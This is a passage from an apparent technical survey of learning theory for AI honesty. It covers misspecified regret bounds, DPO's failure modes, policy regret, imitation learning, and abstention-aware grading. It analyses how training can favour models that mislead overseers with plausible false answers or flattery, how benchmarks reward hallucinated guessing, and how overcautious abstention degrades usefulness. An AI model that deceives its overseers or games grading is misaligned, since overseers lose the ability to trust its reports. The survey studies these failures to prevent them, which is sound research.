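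A cleverer learner could avoid this particular trap. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every learner, including those whose policies have nothing to do with the class. Regret here is the average shortfall per question from the best possible answers, so it includes the shortfall of the class. Let ε be the mean squared error of the best of M reward models, n the number of graded answers, and C a measure of how rarely the data include the answers that matter. With grades between 0 and 1, some true reward forces an expected regret of at least

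(1/48) × (√(Cε) + √(C log₂ M / n))

Suppose C is 10, ε is 0.0025 and M is 1,024. With a million graded answers, the two terms in the brackets are 0.158 and 0.01. With 100 million, the second falls to 0.001, but the first, which comes from the class, stays at 0.158.

The proof spreads the class's errors over so many topics that the learner has too little data to correct them. With a million grades, half the questions fall into 107,500 topics. On each topic, one of two answers is better by 0.22, but every reward model in the class rates them equally. The learner sees fewer than five grades per topic, and on most topics none for the rarer answer, so it often has to guess which answer is better.

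The number of topics in this construction grows with the amount of data, so the bound does not show that one fixed problem stays unsolvable as data accumulate. It also does not contradict Amortila and colleagues, whose ε limits the error on every input instead of the average error. In Lee and colleagues' construction, the best reward model's largest error is 0.22, and the regret is of the same order.

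### Preference optimisation with too small a class

Other methods learn from a person's choice of the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to these choices, then train the policy to earn high reward while staying close to the base model it started as. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It defines an answer's implied reward as a constant, β, times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that answer to the base model's, and adjusts the policy until the implied rewards fit the choices.

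The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy class can express every possible distribution over answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can go wrong when it can't. Their example has three possible answers and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of the answers are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The table adds labels to the answers and sets β to 1.

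| Answer | True reward | Base model (θ = 0) | Mostly vague–false comparisons (θ = 1) | Mostly vague–complete comparisons (θ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2 | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Honest and complete | 3 | 33% | 9% | 51% |
| False | 1 | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.20 |

When nearly all the comparisons are between vague and false answers, and people correctly prefer the vague ones, DPO can fit this preference only by raising θ, which also makes complete answers less likely. Complete answers are the best but become the rarest, and the average reward drops below the base model's. If people had mostly compared vague answers with complete ones, DPO would have lowered θ.

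This is the clearest failure of its kind because the outcome depends only on which pairs people happened to compare. The comparisons are unlimited and follow the true rewards, DPO minimises its loss exactly, and the class contains a better policy.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a variant, AuxDPO, with extra variables that absorb the part of the true reward the policy cannot express. In the example, these variables can raise the implied rewards of vague and complete answers together. Comparisons with false answers then no longer push θ up, and θ ends at −0.5 whichever pairs dominate.

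They also trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. The base model answered 25.4 per cent correctly, compared with 27.1 per cent after DPO training and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO training. DPO still lowered accuracy in some subjects, including history (from 38.1 to 32.6 per cent) and law (from 27.3 to 23.6 per cent). These results fit the theory, but the extra variables could also help for other reasons.

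*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related tradeoff for a family of losses that includes DPO. If minimising one of these losses improves the policy on prompts where the base model did badly, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the base model was already optimal.

RLHF does better in the three-answer example, as long as its reward model is accurate. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result for unlimited data and exact optimisation. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy class is too small, RLHF still finds the best policy in the class, but DPO may not, even when it keeps collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers.

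DPO does better instead when the policy class is large enough but the reward model is too small. Shi and colleagues note that this can easily happen, since one well-known system paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When both are too small, neither method is consistently better. A developer who chooses RLHF to avoid DPO's failure therefore relies on the reward model, which can be wrong, as it was about the flattering answers.

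### Choosing a loss that matches the harm

A different loss would have prevented the flattery. A reward model can predict the difference between the grades of two answers to the same question, instead of the grades themselves. Difficulty then cancels out. The model that got the difference right fits perfectly, and training selects it as soon as the data include one question with both kinds of answer. But this works only because difficulty affected both grades equally. If the overseer gave flattering answers higher grades because they were flattering, the bias would remain in the differences.

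Lee and colleagues tested both losses on 1,000 prompts, using answers from a small Llama model and grades from three existing reward models. With 512 graded answers per training prompt, predicting differences lowered regret by 9.7 to 24 per cent. Predicting the grades themselves worked better in simulations where the class could express the true grades and the data rarely paired good answers with bad ones.

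A developer may not know in advance which loss matches the harm. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) gives an algorithm for omniprediction, or learning one set of predictions that serves many losses. Someone can choose a loss afterwards, convert the predictions into decisions, and do nearly as well as the best predictor in the class for that loss. This would help in a case like P versus Q, where the labels are right and only the penalty is in question, but not with B, because the overseer recorded B's plausible false answers as true.

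Dropping the penalty for wording would not help either, since B would still have the lower loss, 0.01 to A's 0.02. For A to have the lower loss, the overseer would have to catch more than a fifth of B's false answers. A developer could instead pay for a careful audit of a random sample. In 300 answers from each policy, an expert who missed nothing would find about six false ones from A and 30 from B. An auditor who missed the same false answers as the overseer would find about six from A and three from B, and would recommend B.

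## What changes when a model's outputs shape its later inputs?

The comparisons so far have mostly taken the inputs as given. But an AI agent affects its own inputs, because it later has to answer questions about the code it writes. The best policy for the inputs that came up may then be much worse than one that would have led to easier inputs.

### Regret on actual inputs and policy regret

Suppose an agent works on one software project for a million rounds and answers a question about the code each round. In the first few rounds it chooses a tangled design. Every policy in Π misleads the user about tangled code 30 per cent of the time. But one of them, run from the start, would have chosen a simple design and misled the user only 2 per cent of the time.

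The agent gives about 300,000 misleading answers. Ordinary regret compares this count with the number each policy would have given on the same questions, which is also about 300,000 for every policy. The agent's regret is therefore zero, although one policy in the class would have given only 20,000 misleading answers if its own answers had shaped the later questions.

Policy regret instead compares the learner with what would have happened if a single policy had run from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed it because they considered the ordinary definition inadequate when inputs react to the learner. Let aₜ be the policy the learner uses in round t, and let the loss in that round depend on every choice so far. Then

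ordinary regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min over π in Π of Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, π)

policy regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − min over π in Π of Σₜ ℓₜ(π, …, π)

In the software example, the first is zero and the second is 280,000. The two are equal when earlier choices don't affect later losses, as *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (2018) points out. Hedge's bound still holds when each question depends on earlier answers, as long as the losses for a round don't depend on that round's random choice, but it limits only ordinary regret.

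Arora and colleagues prove that no learner with bandit feedback can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. To see why, suppose the learner's first choice is irreversible and is between two designs. One leads to misleading answers 2 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and nothing indicates which is which. However the learner chooses, there is a version of the problem in which it picks the worse design with probability at least one half, so its expected policy regret is at least 140,000.

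Guarantees become possible again when the loss depends only on a limited number of recent choices. Arora and colleagues show how to convert any bandit algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret into one with sublinear policy regret in this case. One way is to keep each policy in place for a long block of rounds. If the memory is 100 rounds and a block lasts 10,000, earlier policies can affect at most 1 per cent of the block, so its average loss mostly reflects the current policy's influence. However, a million rounds then contain only 100 blocks to learn from. The datacentre resets that Buhl and colleagues propose also shorten the memory, since files from one run cannot affect the next. But the papers an agent sends out could still change what people ask it later.

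Low policy regret does not always imply low ordinary regret, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding measure. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether one implies the other, and a small example shows how the implication can fail. Suppose policy A, run from the start, misleads users 2 per cent of the time. Policy B would mislead them only 1 per cent of the time on the questions that A brings about, but B writes tangled code, and run from the start it misleads them 30 per cent of the time. A learner that always follows A has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret after a million rounds is 10,000, far above Hedge's bound of 589 for two policies. A learner that meets the bound therefore cannot always follow A, even though A is the better policy.

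### Imitating an expert on the learner's own inputs

A model trained on an expert's demonstrations has a related problem, because its training inputs all resulted from the expert's behaviour. Its first mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where it may make further mistakes.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, has the expert label the states that the learner itself gets into:

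1. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of them.
3. Add the answers to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the combined data and go back to step 1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). They tested it on two video games, and it did better than earlier methods. The expert was a human in the car racing game and a planning program in Super Mario Bros.

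As Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate it, the guarantee for N rounds of training and tasks of H steps is

extra cost compared with the expert ≤ μH × (best policy's disagreement rate + R_N/N)

The disagreement rate is the share of steps on which the best policy in the class would act differently from the expert, averaged over the states that the learner's successive policies reached. R_N is ordinary regret, with disagreement as the loss. The factor μ is the most that one wrong action can worsen performance if the expert takes over right afterwards. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from the N that training produced.

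Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and μ is 2. If the best policy disagrees with the expert 2 per cent of the time and regret adds 0.5 percentage points, the learner's total loss is at most 50 above the expert's. If one mistake could ruin the rest of the task, μ could be close to 1,000, and the bound would be about 25,000, far above the maximum possible loss of 1,000.

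When the class contains the expert, the disagreement rate is zero and only the regret term remains. Otherwise the disagreement rate depends on which states the learner's own policies reach, and Li and Zhang note that it is hard to control without further assumptions. In the software example, it could be 30 per cent instead of 2 because the learner had already tangled the code.

### When the closer imitation does more harm

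Low regret in imitation can even guarantee a bad outcome. In Li and Zhang's skiing example, the expert takes a fast route at zero cost, and the class contains only two policies. The first takes an easy route, for a total cost of 1. The second takes the fast route but goes wrong at the next turn, for a total cost of 99 in a run of 100 steps. The two policies act differently only at the first fork, where the second agrees with the expert. The second therefore has the lower imitation loss in every round, so any learner with sublinear regret must choose it almost every time.

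Giving serious mistakes more weight doesn't help, because Li and Zhang's proof already uses a loss that does this. It measures how much worse an action makes the outcome if the expert takes over afterwards. The fast route has zero loss because the expert could ski the rest of it safely. Christiano's low-stakes argument uses the same kind of loss, since U[t](y) assumes that an aligned model makes every later decision. If the class contains no aligned model, low regret on this loss may favour a policy that starts a task as an aligned model would but cannot continue it that way.

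DAgger's guarantee also depends on a training method that achieves low regret. Retraining on all the data can fail to do so, because a few new examples can make a very different policy the best fit. Li and Zhang's algorithm, MFTPL-P, makes these changes more gradual. In each round it trains several policies, each on all the expert's answers plus a random number of extra states with randomly chosen actions. It then acts according to the average of these policies. Li and Zhang prove regret of order √N for any finite class, whether or not it contains the expert. The algorithm requires a way to find the best-fitting policy for any dataset and a supply of states that covers everywhere the policies might go.

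Under these conditions, the number of demonstrations needed to make the regret term small grows as μ²H², compared with H⁴ for copying fixed demonstrations. With H = 100 steps and μ = 2, that is 2,500 times fewer demonstrations, ignoring everything else in the formulas. Needing fewer demonstrations does not reduce the best policy's disagreement with the expert.

A simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, needs no extra states because it trains each policy on a random resample of the data already collected. Li and Zhang tested both versions on four simulated robots, using neural networks with two hidden layers as experts. In one set of tests, the learners had a single small hidden layer, so they could not reproduce the expert. Bootstrap-DAgger with five policies earned more reward than DAgger and plain copying on all four robots, but took about twice as long to run as DAgger. When the class did contain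 the expert's average behaviour, DAgger matched Bootstrap-DAgger on one robot.

Li and Zhang also used two of the robots to test where the improvement came from. A single policy trained on data the five policies collected did about as well as the five together. Five policies trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger. The advantage therefore came from the states the five policies reached during training, and averaging the final policies added little. These tests only compare algorithms, so they don't show how close any of them came to the best policy in the class.

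### Learning from rewards alone

Agnostic reinforcement learning avoids the skiing mistake by judging each policy on the results of its own behaviour. The learner plays repeated episodes, each with a fresh start, and has to find a policy π̂ that satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of V(π) − ε

where V(π) is the expected total reward, between 0 and 1, when π acts for the whole episode. This is the same comparison as in policy regret, and fresh starts make it achievable because no early choice is permanent.

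The difficulty is the number of episodes needed. The obvious method tries every policy about 1/ε² times, so a million policies and an ε of 0.1 would require around 100 million episodes. Hedge could handle 10⁴³ policies because the overseer supplied a loss for every policy in every round. Here an episode shows the result of one policy, and is informative about another only if the other would have acted the same way. Acting at random is no better in long tasks, because with two actions per step and 20 steps, any particular sequence of actions comes up about once in a million episodes.

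Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, measure this difficulty by the spanning capacity of the policy class Π. The spanning capacity is the largest number of distinct state-action pairs that the policies in Π can reach at a single step, across all steps and all deterministic environments.

Suppose an agent inspects files for 20 steps and at each step can either continue or raise an alarm. Each policy raises an alarm in exactly one state and continues in all others, so with a billion possible states there are a billion policies. But in any given environment, all of them follow the same path until one raises its alarm, so together they reach at most 21 combinations of state and action at the last step. The spanning capacity of this class is therefore 21. For the class of all possible policies, it can be 2²⁰, or about a million.

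A high spanning capacity makes learning slow because an environment's only reward could be at any one of these combinations. Each episode reaches one combination per step, so the learner may have to try a large share of them to find the reward.

If the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state, the spanning capacity C largely determines how much data it needs. Jia and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and the required confidence, it needs between C/ε² and H × C × ln N/ε² samples. The upper bound comes from simulating a tree of outcomes, including only the branches that some policy in Π would take. Each tree contains at most H × C samples and can be used to evaluate every policy at once, and about (ln N)/ε² trees are enough. The method only has to return to states it has already visited, so a developer could use it by saving snapshots of an agent in a test environment.

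A low spanning capacity is no longer enough for efficient learning when the learner can't go back. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with a vast number of combination locks, and the learner meets one at random in each episode. On a small share of the locks, taking the right action at every step raises the chance of a reward from one-half to three-quarters. On the rest, actions make no difference. The learner can't tell from what it sees along the way whether its last action was right. A learner that could go back would work on one lock until it was solved, but this one almost never meets the same lock twice. The number of episodes it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity, the number of steps and 1/ε.

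A model that talks with the public is in a similar position, because every user has a different history and the developer cannot reset a user to try another answer. Learning becomes feasible again if the class also has what Jia and colleagues call the sunflower property. This requires a small core of policies, with every other policy acting like a core policy until it reaches one of a few special states. The alarm policies have this property. Neural networks seem unlikely to, because changing their weights usually changes their behaviour in many states.

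### An honest expert whom the model cannot fully imitate

Expert advice should shorten this search. Li's thesis considers a learner that can choose any state and action and ask how much reward would follow if the expert took over after that action. If the expert's policy is in Π, the AggreVaTe algorithm finds a policy within ε of the expert's after on the order of H² ln N/ε² episodes. This number does not depend on the spanning capacity.

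If the expert's policy is outside Π, perfectly accurate advice may not help. Li's proof uses an environment with two actions at every step, where each sequence of actions leads to a different place. At one hidden place near the end, the right action earns the full reward. Every other place leads to a final exam, with a question drawn at random from an enormous set. The expert knows all the answers and can earn the full reward from any early position, so it always advises that both actions are equally good in the early steps.

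Each policy in Π follows its own fixed path and can only guess in the exam, but one of them goes to the hidden place and earns as much as the expert. To find it, the learner has to check the possibilities one by one, so with a million policies it needs on the order of a million queries to the expert or a simulator.

Human overseers can give equally unhelpful advice. Suppose a user asks why an experiment failed. An expert overseer could give a full causal explanation and answer ten technical follow-up questions correctly, or she could summarise the measurements. She rates the two openings equally because she could continue either conversation honestly. A model that can summarise the measurements accurately might still invent answers to the follow-up questions, but her ratings do not reflect this because she rates each opening as if she would continue the conversation herself. If she prefers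 the full explanation, imitation training could even teach the model to begin explanations that it cannot finish honestly, as in the skiing example. To detect the problem, she would have to let the model finish the conversation and grade the result, which is reliable only if she can recognise the invented answers.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study a method that does let the learner finish. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward function that scores the expert above the learner, practises to earn that reward, and repeats. Starting practice from states in the expert's demonstrations greatly reduces exploration. But if the expert is outside the model class, some of these states are useless because the learner can't reach them on its own. For example, a robot may be able to complete a backflip from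 the halfway point but not get to that point.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that the learner should practise from states that the best policy in its class would visit. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so the researchers add data from weaker policies that the learner can reproduce. This improved results on simulated robots, including one in a maze with a barrier across the expert's path. An overseer might similarly include transcripts from a less capable but honest model, if one exists, alongside demonstrations by human experts.

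Espinosa-Dice and colleagues' guarantee for practice from the expert's states holds even if the expert is not in the class. It requires approximate policy completeness, which means that the class can improve on any of its policies, one step at a time, almost as well as an unrestricted policy could. Any shortfall in this ability can increase the final error by as much as H times the shortfall, and more practice doesn't remove it.

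### Can gradient methods reach the best policy in the class?

Gradient-based reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what follows if the current policy continues, so it can correct the skiing mistake. If the current policy goes wrong after taking the fast route, that route leads to a cost of 99 and the easy route to a cost of 1, so training shifts the policy towards the easy route.

But training can also stop too early. Suppose a model always opens with a summary and has an average loss of 0.05. Another policy in the class opens with a full explanation, answers the follow-up questions honestly and has an average loss of 0.01. If training changed only the model's opening, the loss would rise to 0.5, because the model handles follow-up questions badly. Changing only its follow-up answers would leave the loss the same, because nobody asks follow-up questions after a summary. No small change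 lowers the loss, so training stays at 0.05.

Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that limits how much training can lose in this way. They call it variational gradient dominance. For every policy π in the class, it requires

cost of π − cost of the best policy in Π ≤ ν × G(π) + ε_vgd

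where G(π) is the largest improvement, judging by the slope at π, from moving towards another policy in Π. If G(π) is zero, π is within ε_vgd of the best policy. In the example above, ε_vgd must be at least 0.04.

Under this condition, Sherman and colleagues prove that several methods come within about ε_vgd of the best policy in the class if each update is accurate enough. The part of the error that depends on the number of updates, K, shrinks like 1/K for one version of an older method, conservative policy iteration, and like 1/K^(2/3) for others. None of these results requires the class to contain an optimal policy.

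Older results relied on completeness, which means that for every policy in the class, another policy in the class makes the best one-step improvement in every state. Completeness implies that the class contains an optimal policy. A small departure from it can make the resulting guarantee useless. Sherman and colleagues show that near-completeness implies their condition with

ε_vgd = completeness error × H² × D

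where H is now the effective length of the task and D measures how much more often an optimal policy visits some state than the learner starts there. With an error of 0.001, H = 100 and D = 10, ε_vgd is 100, which is the highest total cost possible. A direct measurement of ε_vgd might give a much lower figure.

Neural networks don't clearly meet the other assumptions. Most of the theorems need a convex policy class, meaning that if the class contains two policies, it also contains the policy that averages their action probabilities. One network of fixed size generally cannot reproduce the average of two others exactly. Conservative policy iteration doesn't need convexity, but it has to keep every policy it has trained, so after 1,000 updates it stores 1,000 networks. Sherman and colleagues propose a variant that stores at most two, but their proof assumes convexity.

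They also estimated ν while training small networks on four tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a jointed arm, and playing simplified versions of the video games Space Invaders and Breakout. The estimates stayed moderate throughout and fell to about 1 or below near the end of training. This is encouraging, but the experiments could not measure ε_vgd in the same way because the best achievable cost was unknown. Sherman and colleagues instead measured each run against the lowest cost that run reached, so a run that got stuck at 0.05 would appear to have closed the gap completely. Every run reached the optimum on the first two tasks, but some runs could get stuck on the two video games.

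Neural networks therefore plausibly improve steadily under such methods, but it is less clear that they reach the best policy in their class. A developer can partly check this by training several times from different starting points. If one run ends with a dishonesty rate of 2 per cent and another with 6 per cent, the second run's rate is at least four percentage points above that of the best policy. If every run ends at 6 per cent, a better policy may still exist, because the runs may all have got stuck in the same way.

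## Can abstaining or asking for help supply an honest comparator?

Nearly every class of language models contains an honest policy that answers "I don't know" to everything, and training could easily find it. Even the trigram model could abstain instead of guessing its endings. Kalai and colleagues also describe an honest policy that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

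But an honest comparator also has to be useful. A policy that never answers has the lowest measured loss only if the overseer sets a very small penalty for "I don't know". The size of that penalty therefore determines which policy the learner is compared with.

### The price of abstaining

Suppose a false answer has a loss of 1 and a correct answer a loss of 0. A selective policy answers 70 per cent of inputs, abstains on the rest and gets 1 per cent of its answers wrong. A guesser answers everything and is wrong 6 per cent of the time. A silent policy always abstains.

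| Price of abstaining | Silent policy's loss | Selective policy's loss | Guesser's loss | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0085 | 0.06 | Silent |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.06 | Selective |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.06 | Guesser |
| 1 | 1 | 0.307 | 0.06 | Guesser |

In a million rounds, the selective policy gives 7,000 false answers and the guesser gives 60,000. With a penalty of 0.2 for each abstention, a learner that always follows the selective policy has a regret of 7,000. Hedge's regret bound for three policies is 741, so a learner that stays within it has to follow the guesser most of the time.

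The switch happens at an abstention penalty of about 0.177. If the guesser does as well as the selective policy on the easier 70 per cent of inputs, it must be wrong on 17.7 per cent of the rest, so abstaining on those inputs is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 0.177. A policy minimises its expected loss by abstaining whenever its chance of being wrong is higher than the penalty. With a penalty of 0.05, it should answer only when it is at least 95 per cent likely to be right. In experiments on four datasets, *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) found that learning algorithms abstained on fewer inputs as the penalty rose.

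Abstaining can also speed up learning. For yes-or-no predictions, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, prove that a learner that may abstain at a price c below one-half can achieve regret of order

log N / (1 − 2c)

which does not grow with the number of rounds. When the policies are evenly split, a guess costs 0.5 on average, so abstaining saves a little each time. With ln N = 100 and c = 0.4, the formula gives 500, compared with Hedge's 7,071 after a million rounds. But the comparator is still the best of the N policies. If that policy gives 20,000 false answers, the learner's total loss can be about 20,500. Abstaining has removed most of the cost of learning and left the cost of the class.

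### Grading that rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This is a price of 1, the last row of the table. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, because some answer always has a chance of being right, and even a small chance is worth more than zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining, though under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing falsehoods.

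They propose adding the grading rule to each question. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with these scores:

- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. A model whose answer has probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is above t. In the terms used above, the loss for abstaining is 1 − t. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to a penalty of 19, and a loss of 0.2 to a penalty of 4.

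Stating the threshold matters because different uses need different thresholds. For example, a made-up weight limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does best at some thresholds and a bold one at others. One policy can be best at every threshold if the model can read it, because the model can then guess when the instructions allow it and abstain when they don't.

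*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of a model that guesses outscoring one that often abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

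They also tested a simple way of reducing errors on four leading models of 2025. The model answers each question twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary grading this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who picked systems by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the grading rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so the silent policy would have beaten them.

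### Do models learn when to abstain?

Pretraining gives a model little reason to abstain, since it rewards matching the training text. Kalai and colleagues analyse a simplified setting in which facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. A model is calibrated if things it considers 70 per cent likely are true about 70 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a well-calibrated pretrained model should give false answers about at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. This holds even if the text has no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know", so later training has to teach the model to abstain.

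Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested how well models abstain when asked about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers containing over 2.3 trillion tokens, so any information a model gives about the remaining names is almost certainly invented. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each reply was an abstention, and its classifications agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

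Six widely used small models failed to abstain 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether a thing existed, but 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. On a subset of invented technical terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 2.8 per cent of questions about existence and 35 per cent of questions about meaning. These gaps suggest that the missing honesty is partly a failure of training, and not only a limit on what the model can express. A policy that first checked whether a term exists could presumably avoid many of these made-up answers with the same weights. All 21 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

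A high rate of abstention can also reflect general caution. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones, which moves them towards the silent policy. Abstaining doesn't guarantee honesty either. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained false claims about related things. An overseer who assigned all 64 only the loss for abstaining would have missed those false claims.

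*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching abstention to Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model. The first was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These rewards rank policies exactly as a loss of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and 1 − t for abstaining would. The second trained a separate selector to decide which of the model's answers to show, without changing the answers themselves. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 training questions, and the researchers calibrated its estimates on 500 more. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being correct was above t.

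The tests used 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 500 from NQ-Open, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning. The baseline filter in the table uses the original model's calibrated confidence. Scores are per 100 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong when answering | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong when answering | NQ-Open: score |
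|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.12 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.86 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.91 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.25 |
| Baseline filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.42 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.08 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.25 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.20 |
| Silent policy | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the baseline filter and was wrong less often. On NQ-Open, every method did worse than always abstaining, which scores zero. At a threshold of 0.85, a system beats always abstaining only if fewer than 15 per cent of its answers are wrong. The selector's error rate at that threshold was 11.3 per cent on TriviaQA but 33.8 per cent on NQ-Open, for which nobody had recalibrated it. Some of the shortfall arose because the automatic grader rejected correct answers with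 unexpected wording. After partial corrections by hand, the selector's NQ-Open score was −0.40, too close to zero to say whether it beats always abstaining.

The changes to reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement across three repetitions. Terven and colleagues point out one possible obstacle. Their method compares each sampled response with the average reward of the others in its group. In a group of two correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer is 0.67 above the average of the other three and each wrong one is 0.67 below it, whether t is 0.6 or 0.9. The value of t affects training directly only if some of the sampled responses are abstentions, so a model that never abstains may not learn when it should. With 12 training runs on one model, the study can't show that reinforcement learning is generally worse at teaching models when to abstain.

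### Can an overseer abstain and keep regret bounded?

Overseers might also want to avoid some questions, for instance if they suspect that a model's arguments on a subject could manipulate them. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, asks whether an oversight method can abstain on unsafe questions and still guarantee bounded regret. It lists this as a new question with no known earlier work, and suggests formalising "selective debate", a version of debate that can abstain on some questions.

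The answer depends on whether the comparator must abstain on the same questions. Suppose an oversight method abstains on 2 per cent of a million questions, with a loss of 0.2 each, for a total loss of 4,000. If every policy in the comparison must abstain on those questions too, they all incur the same loss and regret is unaffected. If the comparator may answer them and gets them right, abstaining adds 4,000 to regret in every million rounds, which is linear growth. A regret bound is easier to prove when the comparator must also abstain, but it doesn't count the value of the missing answers.

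AISI also notes that abstaining removes the model's responses to difficult inputs from training. A model that abstains on every question about monitoring never gets a grade on one, so it has no chance to improve. Grading a small random sample of answers would help, but only if the overseer can judge them safely. Otherwise someone else has to supply the correct answers.

### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent that is unsure can ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising an AI surgeon. The mentor shows what they would do in that situation. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent never observes it. Multiplying the payoffs gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's, on the same inputs.

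Plaut and colleagues also set a stricter aim than the usual sublinear regret, which allows total regret to keep growing. That is inadequate if a single failure is irreparable, so they want total regret to shrink towards zero. They want the same for the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

Their algorithm combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
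2. Otherwise, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. Look through the stored inputs for a similar one on which the mentor took that action. If none is close enough, ask the mentor and store the answer.
4. If there is one, take the proposed action.

Hedge limits how often the agent departs from the mentor, and the test limits the harm from each departure. The second limit assumes local generalisation: if the mentor took an action on one input, taking it on another input is worse than what the mentor would have done there by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

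Suppose inputs are points on a line of length 1, L is 1 and the game lasts a million rounds. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the algorithm treats two inputs as similar when they are within 0.0001 of each other. It departs from the mentor about 100 times, and each departure lowers its chance of getting through all the rounds by at most 0.0001, so that chance is at most 0.01 below the mentor's. It asks for help about 100,000 times.

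For inputs with n dimensions, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both guarantees weaken quickly as n rises. With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the formulas give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions. It would take 10⁴² rounds for the share of rounds with questions to fall to a tenth. Numerical representations of text usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so for a language model the theorem is better read as showing what is possible in principle than as predicting actual performance.

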